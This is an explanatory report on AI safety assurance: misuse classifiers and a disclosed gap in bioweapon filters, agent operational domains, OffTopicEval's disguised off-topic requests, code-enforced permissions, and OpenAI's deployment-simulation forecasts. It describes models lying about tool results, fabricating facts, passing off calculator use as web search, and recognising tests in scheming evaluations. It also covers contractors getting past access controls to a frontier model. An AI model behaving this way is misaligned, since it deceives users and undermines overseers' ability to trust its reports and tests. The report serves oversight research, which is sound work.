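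A second detector can supply some of the missing labels. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Anthropic's Claude judges the safety of each conversation right after responding. At a 1% false-positive rate, it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Since June 2026 it has also revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed, which is good evidence that a classifier's misses can go unnoticed in real traffic. But the 78% measures agreement with the stronger classifier, so it doesn't count harmful conversations that both missed.

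### Anthropic's unfiltered feedback traffic

Anthropic also has classifiers meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. It first deployed models with this safeguard in May 2025, but until April 2026 the classifiers did not run on its human-feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. Anthropic disclosed this in its *Risk Report* (2026) on 14 August.

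About 50,000 people had access to the platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations. Outside vendors, many with weak screening, had vetted them. Anthropic thought a malicious person could probably have been hired by one of these vendors before April 2026.

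The cause was a setting intended only for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have flagged. Anthropic had kept the conversations, but nothing directed a reviewer to the dangerous ones.

Neither The Next Web nor *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the website yage.ai, explains how Anthropic found the gap. In the month the gap ended, Anthropic learned from an outside tip that contractors had misused their access in a separate incident. It might have discovered the missing classifiers while investigating that incident, but this is a guess.

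Anthropic then had a model, Claude Sonnet 5, read every message that people had sent during the eleven months. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

| Origin of the flagged transcripts | Number | What staff read |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | Not reported |
| Red-teaming (deliberate attempts to elicit dangerous answers) | 378 | 30 chosen at random |
| Other conversations | 62 | All 62 |

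Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

This is reassuring about the 62 conversations, but less so about the others, because genuine misuse by a red-teamer would look much like the assigned work. If one of the 378 red-teaming transcripts had been genuine misuse, and staff drew their 30 from those, they would have had a 92% chance of missing it. The review also depends on how many dangerous conversations Sonnet 5 failed to flag. Anthropic knows which conversations in the red-teaming exercises were deliberate attempts to get dangerous answers, so it could estimate Sonnet 5's detection rate from the share of those that were flagged. Reading unflagged transcripts at random would help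 less. If staff read 3,000 and found no misuse, they could be 95% confident that the rate was below about 0.1%, which could still mean as many as 133,000 of the 133 million exchanges.

Anthropic's February report rated the risk as very low while the gap was still open, and it "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". After the discovery, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk at that time to low, and it now sees "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

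### An inventory of routes

No test on classifier scores could have found this gap, because there were no scores from the feedback platforms to test. A monitor on Anthropic's public traffic could have worked perfectly for all eleven months and still missed it. The missing safeguard was an inventory of every route by which a request can reach a model, listing for each route the models available, the classifiers that must run, where their records go and who is responsible. A route passes the membership test if every required classifier is actually running on it.

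An inventory can omit something, just as a driverless car's list of operating conditions can. One compiled from memory for the February report might well have left out the feedback platforms. A safer method is to start from the servers that run the models and match each request with a classifier record. The feedback traffic averaged about 400,000 exchanges a day, so this check would have shown a very large mismatch. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* recommends this kind of matching, using an independent service that records each request before allowing it through. It also recommends that logging continue when someone switches off blocking.

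Matching records shows that a classifier ran, but not that it worked. To check that it works, the commentary suggests regularly sending test inputs that the classifier should catch. If a working classifier catches 95% of these inputs and its errors are independent, it will miss three in a row only about once in 8,000 attempts. Three misses in a row on one route are therefore strong evidence that the classifier is switched off or broken there. Leong's monitor, by contrast, needed dozens of changed prompts to raise an alarm, and even then the cause might have been a burst of creative writing.

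An analyst with a stream of scores can run the statistical test, but the inventory requires someone who can access every team's systems and has the authority to close a route. The inventory has to come first because the scores cover only the traffic that the classifier reads. It also has to be repeated whenever a setting changes, because a single switch removed a safeguard from an entire platform.

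The inventory needs an entry for each combination of route and model, not just a list of platforms, and the access records have to show who is using each combination. In the incident that the outside tip revealed, a few contractors exploited a flaw to get an access key and used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, running without the blocking biological classifiers. The Next Web reported that Anthropic contained the model within 90 minutes of learning of the incident.

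Employees' use of the models is another route. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes wider monitoring that now covers "most other forms" of internal use of its frontier models as agents. It also describes planned controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. An inventory would have to list the forms of use that this monitoring doesn't cover.

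## Language-model agents: stating a domain and recognising its edge

An inventory of routes records where a model runs, but not which tasks its safety tests cover. A driverless car has an operational design domain (ODD), which lists the conditions it is designed to operate in. A general language model can draft a contract, advise a patient or delete a file, but it usually comes without an equivalent list.

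Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, proposed writing one. Most audits examine a model's general properties without a stated use, and a general model has too many uses for anyone to assess the risks of them all. Aviation regulators avoid this problem by certifying a particular aircraft design against particular requirements. Khlaaf therefore wants a separate risk assessment for each intended use, which assessors would describe under five headings:

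- **Application:** the field of use, such as health, law or finance.
- **Users and agents:** everyone involved, including people whose data trained the model, and the exact role of any human reviewer.
- **Vector:** the part of the system through which harm could arise, such as the training data or the interface.
- **Protected characteristics:** race, age, disability and so on.
- **Assets:** the data, equipment, money and staff at risk.

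Assessors go through the headings together to find hazards. In one of Khlaaf's examples, a skin-cancer classifier may miss cancers on darker skin (health, end user, training data, race, data). This helps with planning, but it gives a running system little to check. "Finance" is far vaguer than "below 60 km/h", and none of the headings specifies which actions the system may take or whether anyone can undo them.

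### Reliability profiles for financial agents

Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, add the missing parts for agents, which are models that use tools to act, for instance by changing files or moving money. They describe the scope of a deployment as

*S* = (*T*, *O*, *A*⁺, *A*⁻, *C*)

*T* is the level of autonomy, from T0 (the agent only reads or makes suggestions) to T4 (it acts without real-time approval). *O* is the ODD, which includes the use case, data, customers and jurisdiction. *A*⁺ and *A*⁻ are the permitted and prohibited kinds of action, and *C* is the set of controls, such as restricted passwords and approval steps. The profile is a claim that the agent works reliably within this scope, and the claim lapses if the agent operates outside any part of it.

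The draft lists 52 candidate use cases, from mortgage origination to insurance claims. When an agent meets a request, resource or situation outside its assessed domain, it should halt, refuse or escalate to a person, as its profile specifies. For example, a market research agent should refuse to work on margin calls, which are demands that an investor deposit more money.

Escalation helps only if the person pays attention. Hsu and colleagues therefore judge autonomy by what happens in practice. If the logs show that reviewers approve everything by reflex, the agent counts as more autonomous than its settings suggest. To test reviewers, a company can occasionally insert a wrong proposal, block it before it takes effect, and count how often they catch it.

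The evidence for each of a profile's four parts (autonomy, domain, actions and controls) has level 1 if it is the institution's own description, 2 if it comes from the institution's own tests, and 3 if it comes from an independent assessor's tests. The profile's overall level is the lowest of the four. A profile with levels 3, 3, 1 and 3 is therefore at level 1, whereas an average of 2.5 would hide that nobody had tested which actions the agent can take.

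The profiles are still a working draft and have no trial results. The first goal is only to let two institutions describe the same deployment in the same words.

### A coding agent gets access to a live database

Suppose engineers test a coding agent on 1,000 bug fixes in a sandbox, an isolated environment that they reset after every run. In 10 runs the agent overwrites data it should have left alone, but the reset undoes the damage. The engineers conclude that the agent causes no lasting harm. A colleague then gives the agent write access to the company's live database and asks it to fix a bug that records some orders twice.

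| Feature | Sandbox tests | New task | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Fix a bug | Fix a bug | Yes |
| Tools | Editor, command line, database program | The same | Yes |
| Permissions | Write to invented test data | Write to live customer data | No |
| Duration | Under an hour | Under an hour | Yes |
| Reversibility | A reset undoes everything | Some changes are permanent | No |
| Network access | No internet | No internet | Yes |

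Four of the six features match. If the operator also recorded the programming language, the size of the code and 32 other features that happened to match, the score would rise to 38 out of 40, or 95%, but the task would be no safer. A score based on the wording of the requests might be even higher, because the colleague may not mention that the database is live.

The guarantee can fail even if the agent behaves no worse than before. If it still overwrites data in 1% of runs and does 50 tasks a week, it will damage real records about once every two weeks. The guarantee depended on the reset, so a sensible membership test would reject any task whose effects the operator can't undo, however high the similarity score.

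Hsu and colleagues' sample profile for a coding agent would exclude the new task. The profile lets the agent read code, run tests and propose changes for a person to merge, but requires a separate assessment for customer-facing systems or looser controls. Hsu and colleagues also treat the same product with different credentials as a different deployment.

Sorting actions by reversibility still takes judgement. The draft's list of 12 action classes puts updating a customer record in the same "reversible" class as proposing a code change. A single update is easy to reverse, but a command that overwrites a million records is much harder to undo once other systems have used the wrong values to send bills.

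Testing one feature at a time can miss dangers that exist only when features are combined. For example, an agent with internet access can't leak customer data if it sees only invented records, and an agent with live data has no obvious way to leak it without a connection, but an agent with both could send customer records to a stranger. Six yes-or-no features make 2⁶ = 64 combinations, and testing the original set-up and then changing each feature separately covers only 7 of them.

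Six on/off features give 64 possible set-ups. Six well-chosen set-ups are enough to include every pair of settings at least once, but not every combination of three, because any three features have eight combinations. It takes about 300 independent runs without a failure to be 95% confident that a set-up's failure rate is below 1%, so testing all 64 would take about 19,200 runs. Engineers can reduce this number by making some combinations impossible. For example, if the software never allows live data and internet access together, 16 of the 64 set-ups no longer need testing.

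### OffTopicEval: recognising requests outside the domain

An agent can refuse a task outside its domain only if it recognises that the task is outside. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) tested this on 20 open-weight models and six closed ones. They gave each model 21 roles, such as a bank assistant or a medical scheduler. The instructions for each role listed permitted and forbidden behaviour and included a standard refusal and examples.

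The agents then received three kinds of request. The first was a set of 50 questions for each role that the agent should answer. The second was a set of 3,351 exam questions on unrelated subjects, which it should refuse. For the third, another language model disguised the exam questions as business for the role without changing what they asked. For example, a maths problem sent to a medical scheduler might become a question about appointments.

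The table gives the share of English requests that some of the models accepted. A perfect agent would score 100%, 0% and 0%.

| Model | Proper requests | Off-topic requests | Disguised off-topic requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 30.3% | 95.8% |
| Gemma-3 (27B) | 73.7% | 5.8% | 81.8% |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1% | 0.7% | 71.3% |
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 99.3% | 19.6% | 64.2% |
| Mistral (24B) | 73.1% | 0.1% | 23.6% |
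| GPT-5 (closed) | 99.1% | 1.6% | 36.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (closed) | 99.8% | 4.9% | 4.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (closed) | 94.8% | 0.1% | 0.8% |

The 12 open-weight models in the main comparison wrongly accepted, on average, 30% of plain off-topic requests and 74% of disguised ones. (The paper's introduction gives 12% and 71%, which don't match its results.) Mistral was the best of the 12 at refusing disguised requests, but it refused more than a quarter of the requests it should have accepted.

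Results for one version of a model may be weak evidence about another. The version of Qwen-3 (30B) that reasons before answering accepted 7% of disguised requests, compared with 76% for the ordinary version. For Qwen-3 (32B), reasoning raised the rate from 83% to 96%.

One mistake also made the next more likely. After Llama-3.3, acting as a human-resources helper, accepted one disguised request, its refusal rate for further disguised requests fell from 69% to 3%. A test that starts a new conversation for every request would miss this drop.

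Lei and colleagues tried adding one of two short instructions to the end of each request. The first was to forget the text above, focus on the original instructions and then respond. It cut Llama-3.3's acceptance of disguised requests from 95.8% to 14.6%, and the model still accepted 98.3% of proper ones. But it also lowered Gemma-3's acceptance of proper requests from 73.7% to 37.1%. The second instruction was to reduce the request to its simplest form before responding. The two instructions helped GPT-5 by similar amounts, but with either one it still accepted about a quarter of the disguised requests.

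The newest models in these tests date from 2025. Operators in late 2026 would need to repeat the tests on the models they use, especially since the closed models of 2025 differed so much.

OffTopicEval tests whether a question belongs to the agent's subject, so even a coding agent that scored well could fail to recognise that the new task is outside the covered range. Fixing a database bug is a normal task for a coding agent. This one is outside the range because of the agent's permissions, which the request may not mention.

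### Enforcing permissions in code

Software can enforce an agent's permissions without relying on the agent's judgement. For example, a database can refuse every write from a read-only account, no matter how the agent interprets its instructions. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) examines how many of an agent's safety rules ordinary software could enforce this way.

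The rules came from three sets of test tasks, for customer service, an in-car assistant and a medical records assistant. Code could enforce 93 of the 126 relevant rules, or 74%. For 88 of the 93, simple measures were enough, such as checking a command's inputs before carrying it out. For example, one airline rule forbids cancelling a flight the customer has already taken. The agent in the test could break this rule because the rule appeared only in its instructions, but a program could enforce it by comparing the booking with the flight record.

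When the enforceable rules were only in the instructions, agents broke them in 20% to 78% of tasks. In the customer-service tests, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 reduced the share of runs with a violation from 52% to 20%. Enforcing the rules in code eliminated a large class of violations, and the agents completed at least as many tasks as before. Hong and colleagues suggest that when the code blocks an action, the agent learns what went wrong and can try a safe alternative.

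The 74% may not apply to other agents. A language model wrote the medical rules, and code could enforce only 60% of those. The three assistants also have narrow jobs and a fixed set of tools. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 collections of safety tests for agents, and none of the 55 for general-purpose agents stated checkable rules for the agent as a whole. A coding agent with a command line is closer to a general-purpose agent, because it can do the same thing in many ways. For example, it may get around the read-only account if it finds another password in a configuration file.

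Code also can't check whether a permitted action is wise. Once the coding agent has write access, the database will accept both correct and disastrous repairs. Hong and colleagues found that rules about tone, invented facts and common sense were also hard to enforce. Their example is a rule against offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. A program could block compensation until the customer types the word "compensation", but it would then reject customers who ask in other words.

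The practical choice is to enforce limits in code where engineers can state them exactly, and to rely on the agent's judgement, or on a second model that reviews its actions, for the rest. For the coding agent, this could mean giving it a read-only account and having a person approve each proposed change to the data.

### Probabilistic contracts at three layers

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, argue that no single check can make an agent safe, because the necessary information becomes available at different times. They propose three layers, each with a contract: if its assumption holds, its guarantee holds with a stated probability. Each layer's guarantee supplies the assumption of the next. Their own example is a care robot, but the layers also fit the coding agent:

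| Layer | When it checks | Question for the coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| User | Before looking at the environment | May this person request a change to customer records? |
| Operational | Before acting | Is this database a test copy or the live one? |
| Functional | While acting | Is this command changing more records than planned? |

The operational layer checks whether the agent's situation falls inside the operational design domain (ODD). It can also reduce the agent's autonomy, restrict its tools or check it again sooner. If it finds a live database, for example, it could withdraw write access and let the agent continue by drafting a proposal for a person to review.

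Bensalem and colleagues answer the objection that a single program might run all three checks by arguing that it would still contain the three stages. This supports keeping the checks separate, though not necessarily in different programs.

Let *p*_U, *p*_O and *p*_F be the probabilities that the three guarantees hold. The probability that they all hold is

P(safe) = *p*_U × *p*_O|U × *p*_F|OU

where *p*_O|U is the probability that the operational guarantee holds given that the user guarantee does, and *p*_F|OU is defined similarly. If these values are 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97, the result is 94%. An operator who knows only the separate probabilities can use a lower bound that holds however the failures are related:

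P(safe) ≥ *p*_U + *p*_O + *p*_F − 2

If three layers each hold 99% of the time, all three hold at once at least 97% of the time. An agent that does 50 tasks a week could still average up to 1.5 unsafe ones.

The paper also gives a tighter lower bound, which adds the probabilities that each pair of layers fails together, but the printed formula is wrong. Suppose all three layers fail together in 10% of runs and never fail otherwise. Each layer then works with probability 0.9, and each of the three pairs fails together with probability 0.1. The formula gives 2.7 − 2 + 0.3 = 100%, but the true probability that all three work is 90%. Adding the probabilities for only two of the three pairs gives a valid bound, which is 90% here.

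Failures like this are plausible if the same language model runs several layers. The simple bound still holds, but these failures can make it far too pessimistic. In this example it gives only 70%.

The larger problem is that nobody knows the probabilities. Bensalem and colleagues present a research position with illustrative numbers, and they identify several things that remain unproved:

- Standard statistical bounds assume independent observations, but each step of an agent depends on the steps before it. A run of 300 steps may provide much less evidence than 300 separate runs.
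- Uncertainty in the estimates accumulates across the layers, and no existing method combines it satisfactorily.
- Replacing the model changes the probabilities, so engineers have to estimate them again.
- Ordinary contracts promise nothing once an assumption fails. Bensalem and colleagues would like a small violation to weaken the guarantee only slightly, but this requires a way to measure how far apart two plans are in meaning, which doesn't yet exist.
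- The contracts cover one agent taking instructions from a person. They don't cover several agents that can mislead one another.

### When the EU Code lets providers reuse evidence

The EU's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI contains rules on how much of the old safety evidence still applies when a provider replaces a model. The Code is a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Its *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces online, covers "systemic" risks such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. According to the European Commission, the chapter concerns only the few providers of the most advanced models.

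A provider can reuse evidence by comparing a new model with a "safe reference model". It must show that the older model meets the criteria for a reference and that the new one is "similarly safe or safer". The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the reference as a model that already complies with the Code, and similar benchmark scores are part of the comparison. The provider must set out its justification in a report to the EU's AI Office.

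A successful comparison reduces the provider's obligations. Providers must normally have independent outside experts evaluate a model, but the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists an exception for models already shown to be comparably safe. Providers that can't find a suitable evaluator after reasonable efforts are also exempt. If the new model is similarly safe for every systemic risk the provider has identified, the provider can also skip the updates that the Code otherwise requires every six months for a provider's most capable models.

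Benchmark scores have the same weakness as the coding agent's similarity score. A model with write access to a live database gets the same score on a fixed set of exam questions as one without it. The Code partly addresses this by requiring a new assessment when circumstances change. In the original report, the provider must state the foreseeable conditions under which its safety argument would no longer hold, much like the "declaration of limitation" that the Ariane inquiry wanted. It must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to think that something has materially undermined the argument. The Code's examples include:

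- one of the stated conditions has occurred;
- the model's abilities, tendencies or opportunities to act have changed materially, for instance through more training, new tools or more computing power per answer;
- people use the model, or build it into other systems, in materially different ways;
- a serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one;
- new findings cast doubt on whether the original tests predict behaviour outside the test environment.

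A provider that deliberately changes a model must finish the new assessment before putting the changed version on the market. Under the rule on incidents, an accident with one model is also a reason to re-examine any other model similar enough to share its safety argument.

These rules would cover a provider that released a new database tool for its model without reassessing the risks, but probably not the colleague who gave the coding agent a password. The provider may never learn of that change, and damage to one company's orders is unlikely to count as a systemic risk. The company itself has to notice that the agent's permissions no longer match the ones it tested.

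## OpenAI's Deployment Simulation: measuring how far tests resemble use

Most published safety tests for agents run in conditions that differ from real use. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 40 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Only five came close to real conditions. Four gave the agent real tools inside a container, a sealed-off computing environment, and one used live websites. Another 34 used simpler sandboxes, often with invented tools, and the last used a language model to make up the tools' responses.

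Li and colleagues conclude that less realistic tests make agents look safer. In one containerised benchmark, agents acted unsafely in 50% to 86% of the tasks that put safety at stake, even when the requests were harmless. In the benchmark with made-up responses, the safest agent failed 23.9% of the time. This comparison is weak because the benchmarks used different tasks and the second figure covers only the safest agent. But even two benchmarks for the same danger can give opposite results. AgentDojo, which is containerised, and InjecAgent, which is not, both hide an attacker's instructions in data the agent reads. Attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded in essentially all of 250 AgentDojo cases and in none of 50 InjecAgent cases.

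*Beyond Benchmark Islands* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem as a mismatch between a benchmark's tasks and the situations an agent meets in deployment. This is the same kind of distribution shift as in the example of the fleet that engineers tested mostly by day. Scores are least reliable for rare situations with severe consequences, which benchmarks often leave out.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

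In June 2026, OpenAI published Deployment Simulation, a method that takes its test cases from real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe its five steps in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Suppose people are using GPT-5.2 and OpenAI is about to release GPT-5.4.

1. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent GPT-5.2 conversations. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
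2. GPT-5.4 writes the next reply, with tools and settings as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. For each kind on the list, another model with fixed instructions, called a grader, marks the replies that show it. The share of marked replies is the forecast.
5. After the release, the same graders mark real GPT-5.4 replies, and the researchers compare the two rates.

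The method simulates only one reply, so it leaves out how a user would have reacted. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

The forecast mainly assumes that people will bring the new model the same mix of conversations and that the simulated environment works like the real one. Step 5 tests both assumptions, but only after the release. It can't reveal the graders' mistakes, because the same graders produce both the predicted and observed rates. If a grader misses half of all lies before and after the release, the forecast will look accurate even though both rates are half of what they should be. The graders for deceptive behaviour also read the model's written reasoning, so they may miss deception that leaves no trace there.

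### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues applied the method to about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four successive GPT-5 models, dating from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content and lying about what a tool returned. They fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at its real results, but made their forecasts for two earlier models retrospectively.

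For nine kinds of forbidden content, OpenAI could compare the simulation with its usual test, a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases, the rate in real use changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of those cases (92%), while the difficult prompts did so in 7 (54%).

The simulation's advantage is smaller than it looks from these percentages. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concern extremist content. No model gave an unsafe answer to those prompts, so the predicted change was zero, which counted as wrong. Without the extremism cases, the simulation was right 9 times out of 10 and the difficult prompts 7 times. OpenAI also can't know before a release which rates will change by a factor of 1.5. Over all 27 cases, the simulation was right 20 times and the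 difficult prompts 16 times.

The simulation also forecasts the rates themselves. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median error is a factor of 1.5, so for a real rate of 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. Some forecasts for GPT-5.4 were much better than others (rates per 100,000 replies):

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
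|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking means using the browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a web search. The forecast of how often it would happen was wrong by a factor of 21, the largest error for GPT-5.4. The forecast was that the behaviour would almost disappear, but it became three times as common.

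Williams and colleagues had also registered a harder comparison in advance, against the simple assumption that every rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2. They scored each forecast *p* against the real rate θ with

loss = −[θ ln *p* + (1 − θ) ln(1 − *p*)]

The simulation had the lower loss for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average loss was slightly higher, so the test gave no evidence that it was better (*p*-value 0.66). The loss gives more weight to common misbehaviour, and three kinds largely decided the result. Fabricated facts and calculator hacking counted heavily against the simulation, and lying about tools counted heavily in its favour.

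The simulation was more useful where rates had changed. It had a smaller multiplicative error than the no-change assumption for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. Its average loss was also lower than that of forecasts based on the difficult prompts (*p* = 0.047). The researchers do not treat this as confirmation, because they had corrected a mistake in those forecasts after seeing the results.

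### Changed conversations or an unfaithful environment?

To find out where the errors came from, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on real GPT-5.4 conversations. This gives three rates for each kind of misbehaviour:

- *A*: GPT-5.4 simulated on GPT-5.2 conversations, which is the forecast
- *B*: GPT-5.4 simulated on GPT-5.4 conversations
- *C*: GPT-5.4 in real use

The error of the forecast is then a product of two parts:

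*A*/*C* = (*A*/*B*) × (*B*/*C*)

*A* and *B* share an environment, so *A*/*B* measures the effect of changed conversations. *B* and *C* use the same kind of conversations, so *B*/*C* measures the effect of the environment. The two effects can cancel out. If the changed conversations double the forecast and the environment halves it, the forecast is exactly right even though both assumptions are false.

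The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so for calculator hacking the environment must account for a factor of at least 8 (21 divided by 2.5). The researchers suspect the main cause was that the software used to generate replies differed from ChatGPT's, a problem they have since fixed.

This is encouraging, since OpenAI can repair its own software but can't control what people ask. However, calculating *B* requires conversations with the new model, which don't exist before the release. Before then, OpenAI can replay GPT-5.2's old conversations with the same model and compare its behaviour with what it did at the time. A mismatch would expose a faulty environment, though this check might miss a fault that affects only the new model.

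Misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week for a single model than between one model and the next, partly because OpenAI changed a model's standing instructions while it was in use. Williams and colleagues sampled conversations from a long period and now think that using the most recent ones might have been better.

They also replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The WildChat forecasts were still right about which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Outside auditors, who can't see OpenAI's private conversations, could therefore make rough forecasts.

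### Can a model tell a test from real use?

A test may also fail to predict a model's behaviour in use because the model recognises that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will pass the test and then misbehave in use.

Williams and colleagues measured this with GPT-5.2. They gave transcripts of its work to a fresh copy of the model and asked it to label each one as real use or an evaluation. Other monitors checked GPT-5.2's reasoning for remarks that someone was testing its alignment and for thoughts about how its overseers would judge it.

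| Source of the transcripts | Labelled as an evaluation | Mentions an alignment test | Thinks about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.5% |

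The labels in the first column can also be used to check whether the tests themselves fall inside the range of normal use. Across the standard evaluations, the model labelled 98.9% to 100% of runs as evaluations. On an equal mix of real conversations and standard test runs, it would be right about 97% of the time, so the test runs clearly differ from normal use. The cues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to write a file called solution.py. The real conversations it mislabelled were mostly homework or users trying out the model.

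Simulated conversations pass this membership test. The rates of 5.38% and 5.12% are so close that someone using the labels to guess which conversations were simulated would be right only 50.1% of the time. This is partly by design, because the user's messages are real in both cases and only the last reply could reveal the simulation.

A model can also recognise a test when asked without acting on that recognition. GPT-5.2 labelled every SWE-Bench run as an evaluation, but its reasoning during those runs never mentioned an alignment test. The scheming results are more worrying, because the model mentioned such a test unprompted in more than a quarter of runs.

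In a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models, Anthropic (2025) proposed filtering out test cases that look artificial. It acknowledged that many of its own prompts, though probably not most, contained signs that they weren't real. Such a filter would help when a model correctly recognizes tests, but not when it mistakes a real system for a simulation.

### Simulated tools and the real-or-simulated judge

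Coding agents are harder to simulate than chats. One run can involve hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, databases and websites, and the researchers often can't restore all of these to their earlier state. Running an unreleased model on the live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore had a language model produce the tools' responses. They used about 120,000 coding runs by OpenAI employees with GPT-5.4, and replayed the last turn of each with GPT-5.5. To make the responses realistic, they gave the simulator four aids:

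- the original run, so that an identical command could get an identical response
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in a container where the simulator could execute commands
- a searchable database of tool calls and responses from other runs
- read-only access to network services

A judge based on GPT-5.4 then received two versions of the last turn in random order, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated version 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four.

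A judge that finds no useful clue has to guess, and a guess picks the simulated version half the time. The 49.5% therefore means that this judge could no longer tell the two apart. It doesn't mean that they were the same. Suppose that 99% of the simulated runs were perfect and the other 1% gave themselves away every time. The judge would pick the simulated version in

0.99 × 50% + 0.01 × 0% = 49.5%

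of cases, which is exactly the measured rate. If the faulty 1% were the runs in which an agent did something unusual and dangerous, the simulation would fail where it mattered most.

An average can also hide larger differences that cancel out. If the judge picked the simulated version in 90% of short tasks and 10% of long ones, an equal mix would give 50%, although anyone who knew the pattern could identify the real run 90% of the time. A better judge might also detect clues that this one missed, as might GPT-5.5, the model under test, which is newer than the judge. The researchers improved the simulator and the judge in turn over eight rounds, which made the test harder, but the simulator may still have become good at fooling this particular judge.

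A judge's low accuracy therefore can't prove that a simulation matches reality, although high accuracy proves that it differs. Comparing the rates that an operator cares about is more informative. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4 on its own coding runs, its misbehaviour rates were close to the real ones ("just about, within error bars", in OpenAI's words). This is evidence that the simulation is realistic for the actions GPT-5.4 usually takes. The original run helps the simulator less when a new model takes a very different path, so the simulator's responses are probably least reliable for new behaviour.

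### Excluded traffic, new tools and rare harms

The ChatGPT forecasts cover only part of OpenAI's traffic. Williams and colleagues used conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded temporary chats, employees' chats, the Enterprise version, the coding tool Codex, conversations with attached files, and use through the API, the interface that lets other companies build on the models. If the excluded traffic made up 40% of use and had five times the misbehaviour rate of the rest, the overall rate would be 2.6 times the forecast.

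New tools cause a similar problem. Old conversations contain no requests for a tool that didn't exist yet, and sampling more of them wouldn't add any. The researchers warn that their results are not evidence that the method can handle a sudden change in what a model can do. The same limit applies to the coding agent given write access to a live database, if all the old runs took place in a sandbox.

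Rare harms are a matter of sample size. If a failure has probability *p* per reply, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent replies is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives the largest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a million replies contain no failures, the true failure rate could therefore still be as high as about three per million. At that rate, a service that gives 100 million replies a day would have about 300 failures daily. The true rate could be even higher if the replies aren't independent, for instance because many come from the same users, or if the graders miss some failures. OpenAI puts the practical limit of its experiments at one case in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million replies has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

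Finding a new kind of misbehaviour takes more than one case. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would notice any new kind that appeared at least 10 times in about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations. A kind with a true rate of 2.86 in 100,000 would appear 20 times on average, and the probability of it appearing fewer than 10 times is 0.5%. They found no new kind, which is good evidence that none occurs above that rate if the audit is as sensitive as they assumed. The evidence for its sensitivity is one retrospective success. The audit would have discovered calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to show it, but that behaviour was fairly common.

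For rarer harms, the researchers suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting the result with weights, much as weighted conformal prediction does. Suppose 0.1% of conversations are risky and a failure happens only in those. If a million replies from risky conversations contained no failures, the limit would fall from three per million replies to three per billion. But this limit is wrong if the failure also happens in conversations nobody thought risky.

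### Anthropic's argument from continuity

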